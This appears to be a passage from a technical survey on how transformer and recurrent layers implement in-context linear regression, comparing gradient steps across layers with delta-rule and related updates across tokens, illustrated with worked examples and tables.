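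In a two-dimensional example, the covariance has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, prompts are very long, and w⋆ is chosen so that both directions contribute equally to the loss. With a fixed orientation, one layer reaches zero loss. With random orientations, the loss is the average of (1 − η)^(2L) and (1 − 0.1η)^(2L). With the best η at each depth, the loss is 0.40 for one layer, 0.29 for two, 0.09 for five and 0.012 for ten. Longer prompts can't lower these numbers, because Σ̂ already equals the prompt's true covariance.

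### The scaling law

With only two eigenvalues, the loss eventually falls by a constant factor per layer. Bordelon and colleagues also consider covariances whose eigenvalues follow a power law, λ_k ~ k^(−ν), where k numbers the directions from strongest to weakest. They assume that the directions after the k-th together contribute about k^(−νβ) to the initial loss. A large ν means the eigenvalues fall quickly, and a large β means most of the signal is in the strong directions.

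They add a notion of width by giving the network only N linear combinations of the input coordinates. For randomly rotated covariances, the loss after training time t is then approximately

c_t t^(−β/(2+β)) + c_N N^(−νβ) + c_L L^(−β) + c_n n^(−νβ),

with constants c_t, c_N, c_L and c_n.

The exponent for depth comes from the limit on the step size η, which can't exceed 2/λ_1, where λ_1 is the largest eigenvalue. L steps therefore only remove the error in directions with λ_k larger than about λ_1/L. These are the first L^(1/ν) directions, and the rest contribute (L^(1/ν))^(−νβ) = L^(−β). A width of N features or a prompt of n examples limits the model to at most N or n directions, and the others keep their full contribution.

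Training time t matters because Lη, the total length of the steps, starts at zero and has to grow. In a very deep stack, Lη grows as t^(1/(2+β)), and the loss falls as (Lη)^(−β).

The paper counts compute as C = t n²N²L. At fixed compute, the depth and width terms should be similar in size, which gives L ∝ N^ν for depth L and width N. If ν = 1, depth should grow in proportion to width, and if ν = 2, depth should quadruple when width doubles. If all four terms shrink together with ν = β = 1, the loss falls as C^(−1/8), so doubling the compute lowers it by only about 8 per cent.

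The derivation covers limits in which three of the four resources are infinite and the loss follows a power law in the fourth. The sum is one way to join these limits, and the result on shape depends on using it. In the paper's experiments, increasing only the width or only the depth eventually stopped lowering the loss, while increasing both kept lowering it.

### Separate weights for each layer

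For noiseless prompts with randomly rotated covariances, Bordelon and colleagues find that untying the layers makes no difference. Layers that start with the same step size, such as zero, all receive the same gradient and so remain equal. With the learning rate multiplied by the number of layers, L, the untied model follows exactly the same training path as a looped one, which reuses a single layer.

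As in the two-example calculation earlier, however, equal steps are not the best ones. Changing two of them from η to η + δ and η − δ replaces the factor (1 − ηλ)² on the error by

(1 − (η + δ)λ)(1 − (η − δ)λ) = (1 − ηλ)² − δ²λ².

For small δ, this lowers the average squared error. The looped solution is therefore a saddle in the larger space of untied weights, and gradient flow stays on it only because the layers start exactly equal.

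Unequal steps can reduce the loss much more than equal steps. In the example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, two layers with steps of 1 and 10 remove both components of the error, whatever the orientation, while two equal steps leave a loss of 0.29. For isotropic inputs with n = d, the best unequal steps reduce the loss to 1/(L + 1), which is 0.09 for ten layers, compared with 0.18 for equal steps. In the power-law setting, schedules of unequal steps from numerical analysis double the depth exponent, giving L^(−2β). The exponent β therefore applies to looped stacks and to untied stacks that start from equal layers, but it is not a limit on what untied stacks can do.

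Bordelon and colleagues also analyse training when the input, key, query and value weights are separate. They fix the vectors that read the labels in and the predictions out, and start the other weights at small, balanced values. The loss then falls with training time as t^(−5β/(5β+2)), while the exponent for depth stays at β. For β = 1, the exponent for time rises from 1/3 to 5/7.

The analysis assumes that the value matrix grows only in the direction that updates labels. This rules out GD++, which the transformers learn when their layers can also change the inputs.

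Finally, the authors trained softmax transformers with Adam, using separate weights in each layer, both with and without feedforward blocks. Deeper models again had lower losses, so the benefit of depth isn't limited to linear attention. However, this doesn't show that the softmax layers take gradient steps.

### Does a stack trained on one covariance work on another?

Bordelon and colleagues call the solution that training finds for a fixed covariance brittle, because it fails when the covariance changes. As described earlier, Gatmiry and colleagues proved that a looped stack trained on one covariance generalises to others, but their theorem is about different changes in the covariance.

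If A = Σ⁻¹ and a long prompt has a new covariance Σ′, the theorem's condition amounts to all eigenvalues of AΣ′ lying between 0 and 2. Rotating the covariance can easily violate this condition.

Suppose training used the covariance Σ = diag(1, 0.1), so that A = diag(1, 10). Rotating Σ by an angle θ gives a covariance Σ′ with the same eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues of AΣ′ have product 1 and sum 2 + 8.1 sin²θ.

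| Rotation | Eigenvalues of AΣ′ | Factor on the worst component, per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 1.63 and 0.61 | −0.63 |
| 14.4° | 2 and 0.5 | −1 |
| 20° | 2.56 and 0.39 | −1.56 |
| 90° | 10 and 0.1 | −9 |

At 10 degrees the theorem applies, and ten layers reduce the worst component of the error to about 1 per cent of its initial size. At 20 degrees, which is beyond the theorem's limit, ten layers multiply that component by more than 80.

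The safe amount of rotation depends on the condition number κ of the training covariance. In two dimensions, the largest safe angle θ satisfies sin²θ = κ/(2(κ − 1)²), which gives about 4 degrees for κ = 100. For κ below 2, every rotation is safe. Gatmiry and colleagues trained with Σ = I (κ = 1), which left A close to a multiple of the identity, so rotations had no effect. Their test on a new covariance therefore couldn't have revealed the failure that Bordelon and colleagues describe.

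Training on randomly rotated covariances avoids this failure by making A = ηI. The resulting method is slower and needs more layers on every prompt, including those for which a single well-chosen preconditioner would have been enough.

### Depth for a range of condition numbers

In the rotated setting, all prompts share the same eigenvalues. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, also let the eigenvalues vary. They ask how many layers a stack needs if one set of weights must solve every noiseless prompt whose covariance has eigenvalues between 1 and κ.

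The lower bounds on the number of layers use the fact that multiplying all example inputs and labels by the same number changes neither w⋆ nor the correct answer for the query. But the output of a linear-attention stack is a polynomial in that number, and it equals zero when the number is zero. A polynomial of low degree can't rise from zero and then stay close to a constant over a wide range. If the layers leave the inputs unchanged, the degree grows in proportion to L, and the stack needs at least on the order of √κ layers. If all weights are free, the degree can grow exponentially with L, and the bound falls to order log κ. Both bounds also hold when the attention scores pass through a ReLU.

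Some stacks reach these bounds. With fixed inputs, an untied stack can use a different step size in each layer to keep the product of the factors 1 − η_ℓλ small for every λ from 1 to κ. The best such products are rescaled Chebyshev polynomials, which bring the error below ε in order √κ log(1/ε) layers. A looped stack has only one step size and needs order κ log(1/ε) layers. With free weights, order log κ layers are enough for GD++ and for the Newton construction of Fu and colleagues. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that the Newton construction uses the same weights in each iteration.

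The differences are large even for moderate κ. The table gives the number of layers needed to reduce the error in every direction to below 1 per cent of its initial value. The GD++ numbers use the schedule of Vladymyrov and colleagues.

| Stack | κ = 100 | κ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, fixed inputs | 231 | 23,026 |
| Untied, fixed inputs | 27 | 265 |
| GD++ | 9 | 15 |

Unequal steps are less robust, though. Suppose an untied stack of three layers trains only on long prompts with covariances I, 2I and 10I. Steps of 1, 1/2 and 1/10 give zero loss because, for each covariance, one layer removes the error completely. On a prompt with covariance 6I, the three layers multiply the error by −5, −2 and 0.4. Together they multiply it by 4, so the stack predicts −3 times the correct answer.

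Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, for κ ≥ 10, there are training distributions for which some stack of L layers has the lowest possible training loss but a test loss that grows like 9^L. The eigenvalues of the test covariances can lie well inside the range used in training, and a tiny fraction of such prompts is enough to cause a substantial average loss. But the theorem concerns specially chosen distributions and one of possibly many minima, and it doesn't show that training usually ends at such a minimum.

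A looped stack can't fit the three covariances in this way. Its best single step is about 0.16, which after three loops leaves 59 per cent of the error on covariance I but less than 0.01 per cent on 6I. A step that is short enough for the largest eigenvalue in training is also safe for all smaller ones. Gatmiry and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for looped stacks. If training often includes inputs with close to the maximum variance in every direction, the best looped stack with enough loops has a small loss on all covariances in a slightly narrower range.

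The experiments used ten-dimensional inputs, 20 examples per prompt and covariances sI, with s drawn uniformly from 1 to an upper limit of 2, 4 or 8. Wider ranges required more layers, and looped stacks did about as well as untied ones of the same depth. This is consistent with the gap between order κ and order √κ, because the bounds are about the worst prompt, whereas the experiments measured average losses over a small range of s. Random sampling also spreads the eigenvalues of Σ̂, so even when s is fixed, the Marchenko–Pastur formula gives a condition number of about 34 with twice as many examples as dimensions.

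In a second experiment, they trained on 2, 5 or 9 values of s between 1 and 8, then tested on values up to 0.5 away. The looped stacks had a lower loss than the untied ones in all three cases, and the difference was greatest with two training values. A more varied training set therefore reduces the weakness of untied stacks, as the three-covariance example would suggest, because no layer can then specialise in a single eigenvalue.

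Unequal steps also make it hard to stop early. In the same example, the error on a prompt with covariance 10I is −9 times its initial value after one layer and 36 times after two, and the third layer then removes it. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that only equal weights can make the average loss fall at every layer for all covariances.

They therefore suggest using the example tokens to decide when to stop. If w_ℓ fits the examples closely, their label slots are all near zero, and the stack can stop at that layer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error on the query is at most the length of the residual vector times √(x_qᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹x_q), where the columns of X are the example inputs. For the worked prompt, the second factor is √2. After three layers the residuals are −0.125 and 0, so the error can't exceed 0.18, and the actual error is 0.125.

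## One step per token: linear attention and the delta rule as recurrences

When each token is a step, a single layer revises its linear model at every example. The rule for updating the state determines how much these revisions improve the model.

### Linear attention as a running sum

Under a causal mask, the output at token t is the sum of v_i (k_i·q_t) over all i ≤ t. Each term equals (v_i k_iᵀ) q_t, so we can take the query out of the sum and write

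S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ,  o_t = S_t q_t,  with S_0 = 0.

The state S_t is a matrix with one row for each entry of a value vector and one column for each entry of a key vector, so its size does not depend on the prompt's length. This is the recurrence of Katharopoulos and colleagues without their feature function and normalisation.

In the regression task, the keys are the inputs x_t, the values are the labels y_t, and a constant β scales each update. Each label is a single number, so the state has one row, the weight vector w_t of the current linear model. The update becomes w_t = w_(t−1) + βy_t x_t, and the prediction for the query x_q is w_n·x_q.

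To compare this with gradient descent, take the squared error on one pair:

ℓ_t(S) = ½‖v_t − S k_t‖²,  ∇ℓ_t(S) = −(v_t − S k_t) k_tᵀ.

At S = 0 the gradient is −v_t k_tᵀ, which is exactly the term that linear attention adds, with the opposite sign. With the factor β, the state is therefore

S_t = −β[∇ℓ_1(0) + ∇ℓ_2(0) + … + ∇ℓ_t(0)].

All these gradients are evaluated at S = 0, even after the state has moved away from zero. After n examples, the layer has therefore taken a single batch gradient step from zero, adding up the sum one token at a time.

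*Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (Lai, Kang and colleagues, 2025) derives linear attention's update as an online gradient step on the loss −v_t·(S k_t). The gradient of this loss is −v_t k_tᵀ at every S, so n tokens make n steps. But this loss doesn't measure prediction error, because it keeps falling as S k_t grows in the direction of v_t, even after the prediction has passed the correct value. On the squared error, which the regression task needs, linear attention makes only one step.

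### The delta rule

The delta rule takes the gradient at the current state instead:

S_t = S_(t−1) − β_t ∇ℓ_t(S_(t−1)) = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ.

The product S_(t−1) k_t is the current prediction of the value for the new key, and the update writes only the difference between the actual value and this prediction. This is one step of online gradient descent on the squared error. Signal-processing engineers have used the same rule for decades under the name least mean squares, and a neural-network layer built on it is usually called DeltaNet.

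On the two-example prompt, with β = 0.5 and the examples in their original order, both rules give w_1 = (0.5, 0) after the first example. Linear attention then adds 0.5·2·(1, 1), using the whole label of the second example. The delta rule subtracts the prediction w_1·x_2 = 0.5 from that label, which leaves a residual of 1.5, and adds 0.5·1.5·(1, 1).

| | Linear attention | Delta rule | Delta rule, examples swapped |
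|---|---|---|---|
| After one example | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 1) |
| After both examples | (1.5, 1) | (1.25, 0.75) | (1, 1) |
| Prediction for x_q | 4 | 3.25 | 3 |

Swapping the examples changes the result of the delta rule but not that of linear attention, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. For the delta rule, the error e_t = w_t − w⋆ follows

e_t = (I − βx_t x_tᵀ) e_(t−1),

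and these matrices generally give different products in different orders. The exact answer in the swapped order is luck. The first input is then (1, 1), which is parallel to w⋆, and β happens to be the right length to reach w⋆ in one step.

Each update multiplies the residual of its own example by 1 − β‖x_t‖², so the residual shrinks when 0 < β‖x_t‖² < 2 (Song and Chen, 2026, *One Token, Many Lessons*). In the prompt, this factor is 0.5 for x_1 and 0 for x_2, so after the last update the model fits the second example exactly. An update can also change the predictions for other examples. Here, the last update changed the residual for x_1 from 0.5 to −0.25.

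The query must read the state without changing it. In linear attention, the query's update is zero because its label slot holds 0. The delta rule would instead treat that 0 as a label to learn. On the prompt, the prediction of 3.25 would give an error of −3.25, and updating with β = 0.5 before reading the state would change the prediction to −4.875. The layer therefore needs β_t = 0 at the query. DeltaNet computes β_t from the token with trained weights, so it could learn to make β_t very small at the query if the token can be recognised as one.

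DeltaNet also rescales every key to length one, which keeps the recurrence stable but changes the regression problem. The labels y_i = w⋆·x_i are computed from the original inputs, so a single weight vector may not fit them all once the inputs are rescaled. The numbers here use inputs at their original length.

### Chunks of tokens between the two rules

In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a class of layers that includes both rules as special cases. The state of a test-time-training layer is a small model with weights W, which the layer trains by gradient descent as the tokens arrive. This model can be linear or a two-layer network. "Test time" means the forward pass, after the network's own weights have stopped changing.

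The layer divides the sequence into chunks of b tokens. For a token t, it uses

W_t = W_(t−1) − β∇ℓ_t(W_c),

where W_c is the state at the end of the previous chunk, or the initial state if t is in the first chunk. All gradients in a chunk come from the same weights, and the next chunk starts from the updated ones. With a linear model and W_0 = 0, one chunk for the whole prompt gives linear attention, and one token per chunk gives the delta rule. On the two-example prompt, b = 2 ends at (1.5, 1) and b = 1 at (1.25, 0.75).

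Sun and colleagues prove the equivalence with linear attention for a step size of ½, because they define the squared error without the factor ½. Their reason for using chunks is speed. A computer can calculate all gradients in a chunk in parallel, while a chunk size of one makes every gradient wait for the previous update. (Other work has found a way to process the delta rule in parallel blocks without changing its result. Those blocks only reorganise the calculation, whereas the chunk size of a test-time-training layer changes the algorithm.)

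For Gaussian inputs with covariance I and labels without noise, we can calculate exactly how chunk size affects the regression error. A chunk of b new examples, with the best constant β = 1/(b + d + 1), multiplies the average squared error by (d + 1)/(b + d + 1). After n examples, the error per dimension is therefore

[(d + 1)/(b + d + 1)]^(n/b),

where 1 corresponds to always predicting zero. The table gives the result for 40 examples in ten dimensions.

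| Chunk size b | Successive steps | Best β | Average error per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (linear attention) | 1 | 0.020 | 0.216 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.032 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.048 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| 1 (delta rule) | 40 | 0.083 | 0.031 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few divisions. Increasing the number of chunks from one to four reduces the error by almost two thirds, while increasing it from 10 to 40 reduces it by less than a third. Sun and colleagues tested chunk size only on language, where reducing it from 2,048 tokens to 16 gave the largest improvement in their series of changes. Their final linear layer uses b = 16 and adds normalisation and a residual connection to the small model, so it is neither linear attention nor the delta rule.

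### Ordering the rules by how they solve the regression

*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) describes all these layers in the same way. A layer stores key-value pairs by fitting a function from keys to values, then evaluates that function at the query. The designer chooses how much weight each pair gets, what kind of function to fit, and which algorithm fits it. Layers with a forgetting factor, for example, give less weight to older pairs. This is useful when the relation between keys and values drifts, but in the regression task w⋆ is the same throughout the prompt, so forgetting only discards information.

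With equal weights and a linear function, only the algorithm differs. Let H_t = Σ_(i≤t) k_i k_iᵀ. If H_t is invertible, the exact least-squares solution is

S_t = (Σ_(i≤t) v_i k_iᵀ) H_t⁻¹.

Linear attention leaves out the factor H_t⁻¹. Wang and colleagues place linear attention and the method that includes this factor at opposite ends of a scale, because both take a single batch step from zero, but the first uses no preconditioner and the second uses a perfect one. Linear attention is exact when the keys are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one), because H_t⁻¹ then has nothing to correct.

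The delta rule approaches the same solution through a series of cheap steps. We can also write the exact solution as a series of corrections, one per token:

S_t = S_(t−1) + (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ H_t⁻¹.

This is recursive least squares, another classic of signal processing. It has the same residual as the delta rule, but the matrix H_t⁻¹ replaces the number β_t. (To start the recursion before H_t is invertible, one adds a small multiple of the identity to it.)

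On the prompt, the exact solution after the first example is (1, 0), so the residual of the second example is 1. The delta rule would correct this residual by moving along x_2 = (1, 1), which would worsen the fit to the first example. Multiplying (1, 1) by H_2⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 2] gives (0, 1), which is perpendicular to x_1. The model moves to (1, 1), which fits both examples.

Several recent layers try to get closer to this correction than the delta rule does, or to get more out of each token.

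### Several steps per token

Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, make m delta updates at every token. Starting from S_(t,0) = S_(t−1), the layer computes

S_(t,j) = S_(t,j−1) + β_(t,j) (v_(t,j) − S_(t,j−1) k_(t,j)) k_(t,j)ᵀ for j = 1, …, m,

and passes on S_t = S_(t,m). Every step has its own trained matrices, so one token produces m different keys, values and step sizes. The computation takes about m times as long as for DeltaNet.

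Taking several steps per token helps only if their keys differ. Siems and colleagues point out that steps with identical keys are equivalent to one step with a different β. If the value is also the same, two steps of β equal a single step of 2β − β²‖k‖². On the prompt, taking two steps of 0.5 at each example gives weights of (0.75, 0) after the first example and (1.375, 0.625) after the second. The prediction is 3.375, worse than the 3.25 from one step per example. The repeated steps fit the first example more closely, but the second example then undoes more of that fit.

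An ordinary regression token contains only one input and its label, so extra steps add no new equation. They could help if an earlier layer had copied other examples into the token. Siems and colleagues designed their layer for a different kind of problem, such as tracking the order of objects as instructions rearrange them. In their experiments, one layer with two steps per token learned to track three objects, whereas DeltaNet needed three layers. These results show that extra steps can replace some depth, but not that they speed up regression.

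Song and Chen get a related effect without changing the update rule. After computing the keys and values, their layer mixes each token's key and value with those of the three tokens before it, using weights that depend on the content. This makes consecutive pairs more similar, so the layer takes something close to several steps on the same pair. In the regression task, this has the same drawback as repeating a step, and it also mixes examples that the layer should keep separate.

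### A preconditioner that changes from token to token

The delta rule has the same difficulty with unequal variances as gradient descent across layers. The average error along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − βλ per example, and the total variance of the inputs limits how large β can be. For the five eigenvalues used earlier (1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625), the β that works best in the strongest directions is about 0.19. With that β, halving the average error in the weakest direction takes about 59 examples.

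Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSDN*, published in May 2026, address this with a separate step size for each coordinate of the key. Let p_t be a vector of positive numbers and let ⊙ denote multiplication entry by entry. The update is

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t)(p_t ⊙ k_t)ᵀ,

so the preconditioner is the diagonal matrix with the entries of p_t. It multiplies the residual of the current pair by ρ_t = 1 − β_t Σ_j p_(t,j) k_(t,j)². The layer then adjusts the preconditioner itself by a gradient step:

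p_(t+1) = p_t + μβ_t (ρ_t/‖k_t‖²)(k_t ⊙ k_t),

where μ is a small learning rate. If the last update was too short, ρ_t is positive and the entries grow. If it overshot, they shrink. Coordinates where the key is large change the most. Since the formula contains only keys and step sizes, the layer can compute all the p_t before it processes any values.

This preconditioner is computed from the current prompt, like the one in GD++, but it is much weaker than H_t⁻¹. A diagonal matrix can't correct for correlations between coordinates, so it could not have turned (1, 1) into the direction (0, 1) in the example above. The preconditioner also changes slowly. Zhou and colleagues use μ = 0.003, keep all entries between 0.5 and 2, and rescale keys to length one, so each entry changes by less than 0.003 per token, or less than 0.12 over a prompt of 40 examples. With the same μ and p_1 = (1, 1), the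 two-example prompt gives (1.2506, 0.75), almost the same result as without a preconditioner.

The theory also has a gap. The strongest theorem compares the method with an ideal matrix preconditioner, but it assumes gradients averaged over all data, which the layer doesn't have. A second theorem covers the rule the layer uses and bounds how well each update fits its own token, but fitting the current token perfectly can leave errors on earlier ones, as the worked example showed. The experiments are on language models, where the layer recalled information from the prompt better than DeltaNet did.

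*FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu et al., 2026) also uses a separate step size for each coordinate, but computes these directly from the current token with trained weights. The step sizes can adjust immediately to the current token, but they don't accumulate information about earlier keys.

### Solving the whole regression at each token

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, compute the exact solution for all tokens so far. Their layer keeps two matrices,

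G_t = γ_t G_(t−1) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ,  H_t = γ_t H_(t−1) + β_t k_t k_tᵀ,

and outputs

o_t = G_t (H_t + Λ)⁻¹ q_t.

The number γ_t, between 0 and 1, controls forgetting, and Λ is a positive diagonal matrix. With γ_t = β_t = 1, this is ridge regression on the first t examples. G_t is the state of linear attention, and H_t contains information about correlations between keys, which linear attention does not store.

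An earlier version of the layer used recursive least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues abandoned it because forgetting made the recursion numerically unstable and processing tokens in sequence made training slow. The new version solves (H_t + Λ) q′ = q_t for a transformed query q′ and then outputs G_t q′. It uses the conjugate gradient method, an iterative method for linear equations that, without rounding errors, needs at most as many steps as there are dimensions. With zero steps, q′ is q_t and the layer reduces to linear attention with forgetting.

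On the prompt, with γ_t = 1, β_t = 0.5 and negligible Λ, the two matrices are G_2 = (1.5, 1) and H_2 = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5]. With zero steps, the prediction is 4, the same as linear attention's. One step changes the query from (2, 1) to (1.6, 0.6) and the prediction to 3, which is correct, but again by luck, because (1.6, 0.6) is not yet the solution. The second step reaches the solution, q′ = (2, 0), which also gives 3.

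These iterations take place inside one layer and at one token, so they are not steps across layers or tokens. They improve the query without changing the stored sums. Each iteration multiplies a vector by H_t. This multiplication has the form of linear attention with the keys in place of the values, and takes about as much computation. The number of iterations needed depends on the condition number of H_t + Λ. Von Oswald and colleagues used 30 iterations in most of their language models, and found that about nine were enough on average when each solve could stop once it was accurate.

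### Error as the prompt gets longer

The update rules differ greatly in how fast the error falls as the number of examples grows. The table gives the average squared error per dimension for d = 10, again with Gaussian inputs of covariance I and no noise.

| Examples | Linear attention, best β for each n | Delta rule, β = 1/(d + 2) | Delta rule, β_t = 1/‖x_t‖² | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
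| 1 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.647 | 0.590 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.419 | 0.349 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.355 | 0.175 | 0.122 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.216 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.0002 | 0.00003 | 0 |

The columns use the formulas (d + 1)/(n + d + 1), [(d + 1)/(d + 2)]ⁿ, (1 − 1/d)ⁿ and 1 − n/d for n ≤ d. With linear attention, halving the error eventually requires doubling the number of examples. With the delta rule, the error falls by a constant factor per example. The exact solution reaches zero error once there are as many examples as dimensions.

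In the fourth column, every update fits its own example exactly. Wang and colleagues obtain this step size as the limit of a layer called Longhorn, which balances fitting the new pair against staying close to the old state. The delta rule with this step size has a lower average error than the one with β = 0.5, although on the two-example prompt it predicts 3.5, compared with 3.25 for β = 0.5.

The delta rule loses some of its advantage when the labels contain noise. With a constant β = 1/(d + 2) and noise of variance σ², the error per dimension levels off at σ²/(d + 2), because every update adds new noise. The least-squares error keeps falling, roughly as σ²/n. To match that, β would have to shrink as the prompt gets longer.

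These figures assume the best step sizes, which training might not find. Wang and colleagues also tested layers with no trained weights on a sequence of 256 correlated keys in 64 dimensions, where each value was the next key, rescaled to length one. Linear attention had the highest error, as expected with correlated keys. The process generating the keys changed a quarter of the way through the sequence. Softmax attention adapted quickly, but the exact least-squares solution kept a high error because it still gave the old pairs full weight. An exact solution is therefore best only if the whole prompt follows one rule, as it does in the regression task.

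### What the architecture fixes and what training must find

The experiments that led to GD++ showed that whether the layers of a stack take plain gradient steps depends on training. A DeltaNet layer's formula, by contrast, is an online gradient step on ½‖v_t − S k_t‖² for any weights, even random ones. Linear attention's batch gradient step and MesaNet's exact solution are also built into their formulas, whatever the weights.

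However, the architecture guarantees only a regression from keys to values, and training determines what the keys and values are. To solve the task in the prompt, the layer needs a key that contains the input x_t, a value that contains its label y_t, suitable step sizes, and a query that reads without writing. A DeltaNet layer with other key and value matrices still performs gradient descent, but on a problem that may be unrelated to w⋆.

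When inputs and labels are separate tokens, the key and value must come from different positions. Recurrent language models usually include a short convolution, which mixes each token with a few before it. Wang and colleagues show that this lets a layer pair one token's content with the previous token's. At a label token, the key could then come from the preceding input and the value from the label itself. The convolution would do the same job as the copying layer in von Oswald and colleagues' 2023 two-layer network, but training would still have to find the right mixing weights.

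## When layer steps and token steps are the same computation, and when they differ

A single linear-attention layer takes one batch gradient descent step from zero weights, whether it sums the examples all at once or one token at a time, so the layer and token interpretations describe the same computation.

A full-mask stack can also run as a series of recurrences, but each layer then has to go through the prompt twice. The first pass adds up the gradient terms from each token to build the state, which is that layer's gradient step. The second pass uses the finished state to compute a prediction for each example and subtracts it from the example's label. The next layer starts with an empty state and the new labels. With β = 0.5, the final states of the first three layers are (1.5, 1), (−0.5, −0.25) and (0.125, 0.125), which add up to the linear model after three layers, (1.125, 0.875).

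Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in the Recurrent State*, designed a recurrent network that works this way. Inputs and labels are separate tokens, so each update uses a window of three tokens: x_t, y_t and the next input x_(t+1). The layer adds y_t x_tᵀ to its state and applies the state to x_(t+1). A single layer trained from random weights had a loss of 0.206, compared with 0.207 for an exact gradient step, and its weights matched the constructed ones. Layers with windows of four or five tokens could also represent the gradient step, because their windows contain the same three tokens, but they did not learn it in training and their loss stayed at about 0.84.

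To take several gradient steps, each layer accumulates Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ as well as Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ. These two sums are enough to calculate the gradient at any weights, so they stay the same from layer to layer while the linear model changes. Trained networks with two, three and four layers had losses of 0.141, 0.111 and 0.092, compared with 0.156, 0.132 and 0.118 for plain gradient descent with tuned steps and 0.108, 0.088 and 0.076 for GD++. As in the transformer stacks, the trained layers reduced the loss more than plain gradient steps did.

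### When one pass of the delta rule gives the same result

The delta rule subtracts the current prediction w_(t−1)·x_t from each label before updating the weights. If the inputs are orthogonal to each other, this prediction is always zero, because w_(t−1) is a combination of earlier inputs. Every update is then βy_t x_t, and one pass of the delta rule gives the same weights as one linear-attention layer, for any β. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1, give the weights (0.5, 0.5) under both rules when β = 0.5.

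The agreement continues beyond the first step. With orthogonal inputs, an update for one example doesn't change the prediction for any other, so a second pass of the delta rule gives the same result as a second batch step. But at most d inputs can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, so a prompt with more examples than dimensions can't satisfy this condition.

For other inputs, the two rules agree approximately when β is small. Up to terms of order β², the state before example t is w_(t−1) = β Σ_(i<t) y_i x_i. Substituting this into the delta rule and adding up the updates gives

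w_n = β Σ_t y_t x_t − β² Σ_(i<t) y_i (x_i·x_t) x_t + O(β³).

The first sum is the batch step. The second sum has one term for each pair of examples, and each term removes the part of the later label that the earlier example already predicts. The order of the examples matters because swapping examples i and t changes their term from y_i (x_i·x_t) x_t to y_t (x_i·x_t) x_i.

With only two examples there are no higher-order terms, so the formula is exact. In the original order, the correction is 0.25·1·1·(1, 1) = (0.25, 0.25), and subtracting it from (1.5, 1) gives the delta rule's (1.25, 0.75). In the reverse order, the correction is 0.25·2·1·(1, 0) = (0.5, 0), and subtracting it gives (1, 1).

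Averaging over all orders replaces the second sum by half the sum over all pairs i ≠ t. This makes the delta rule look less like one batch step than like many short ones. If L layers each take a step of β/L, their model is

β Σ_t y_t x_t − [(L − 1)/(2L)] β² Σ_(i,t) y_i (x_i·x_t) x_t + O(β³),

and the factor (L − 1)/(2L) approaches ½ as L grows. The remaining difference at this order is that the layers' sum includes the pairs with i = t, because they use each example more than once.

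The agreement at small β is of limited practical use because the best step sizes are too large for it to hold. On a task with 40 noiseless examples in ten dimensions and Gaussian inputs of covariance I, the average squared error per dimension at β = 0.001 is 0.922 for linear attention and 0.923 for the delta rule, but neither has learned much. At β = 0.02, about the best value for linear attention, the errors are 0.216 and 0.239. The delta rule is slightly worse here because its corrections make the total movement shorter. At β = 1/12, the best constant value for the delta rule, its error is 0.031, while linear attention overshoots to an error of 8.5.

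### Batch steps across layers and online steps across tokens

The table compares a full-mask stack of L linear-attention layers, with weights that perform plain gradient descent, and a single delta-rule layer.

| | Linear-attention stack | Delta-rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | L | n |
| Weights at which each gradient is taken | The same w_ℓ for all examples | A different w_(t−1) for each example |
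| Effect of example order | None | Changes the result |
| Carried forward | n residuals, from layer to layer | One state, from token to token |
| Uses of each example | L | 1 |
| Can be extended at test time | Loops, if the layers share weights | Tokens |

Either method can take more steps, because L and n are independent. A better comparison is the number of layers needed to match one pass of the delta rule. For large dimension d, inputs with covariance I and noiseless labels, the delta rule with its best constant β leaves an error of e^(−n/d) per dimension. The loss formula of Bordelon and colleagues gives the corresponding error for a stack whose layers share the best constant step size.

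| Examples | Error after one delta-rule pass | Layers needed for a lower error |
|---|---|---|
| n = d/2 | 0.607 | 2 |
| n = d | 0.368 | 3 |
| n = 4d | 0.018 | 4 |
| n = 10d | 0.00005 | 7 |

A pass of several hundred online steps may make only as much progress as a few batch steps, because an online step corrects the error on one example, while a batch step uses all of them. The delta rule still makes more progress per example processed, because the stack of layers has to process every example several times to match it.

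The matrices for different layers, I − η_ℓΣ̂, all contain the same Σ̂, so they commute, unlike the delta rule's matrices I − βx_t x_tᵀ. This also holds when the layers use preconditioners a_ℓΣ⁻¹. Ahn and colleagues showed that swapping two such layers leaves the average error unchanged. Because the matrices commute, the swap also leaves the final prediction unchanged on every prompt.

Tian and colleagues chose batch steps partly because the examples in a prompt are exchangeable. The correct answer doesn't depend on their order, so a good learning method arguably shouldn't either. They add that a gradient from one example is a noisy estimate of the batch gradient. These are reasonable objections to single-example steps, but the layers they trained with the delta rule on their regression task had a lower loss than one exact batch step. This is possible because a method that depends on the order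 of the examples can still be more accurate for every typical order.

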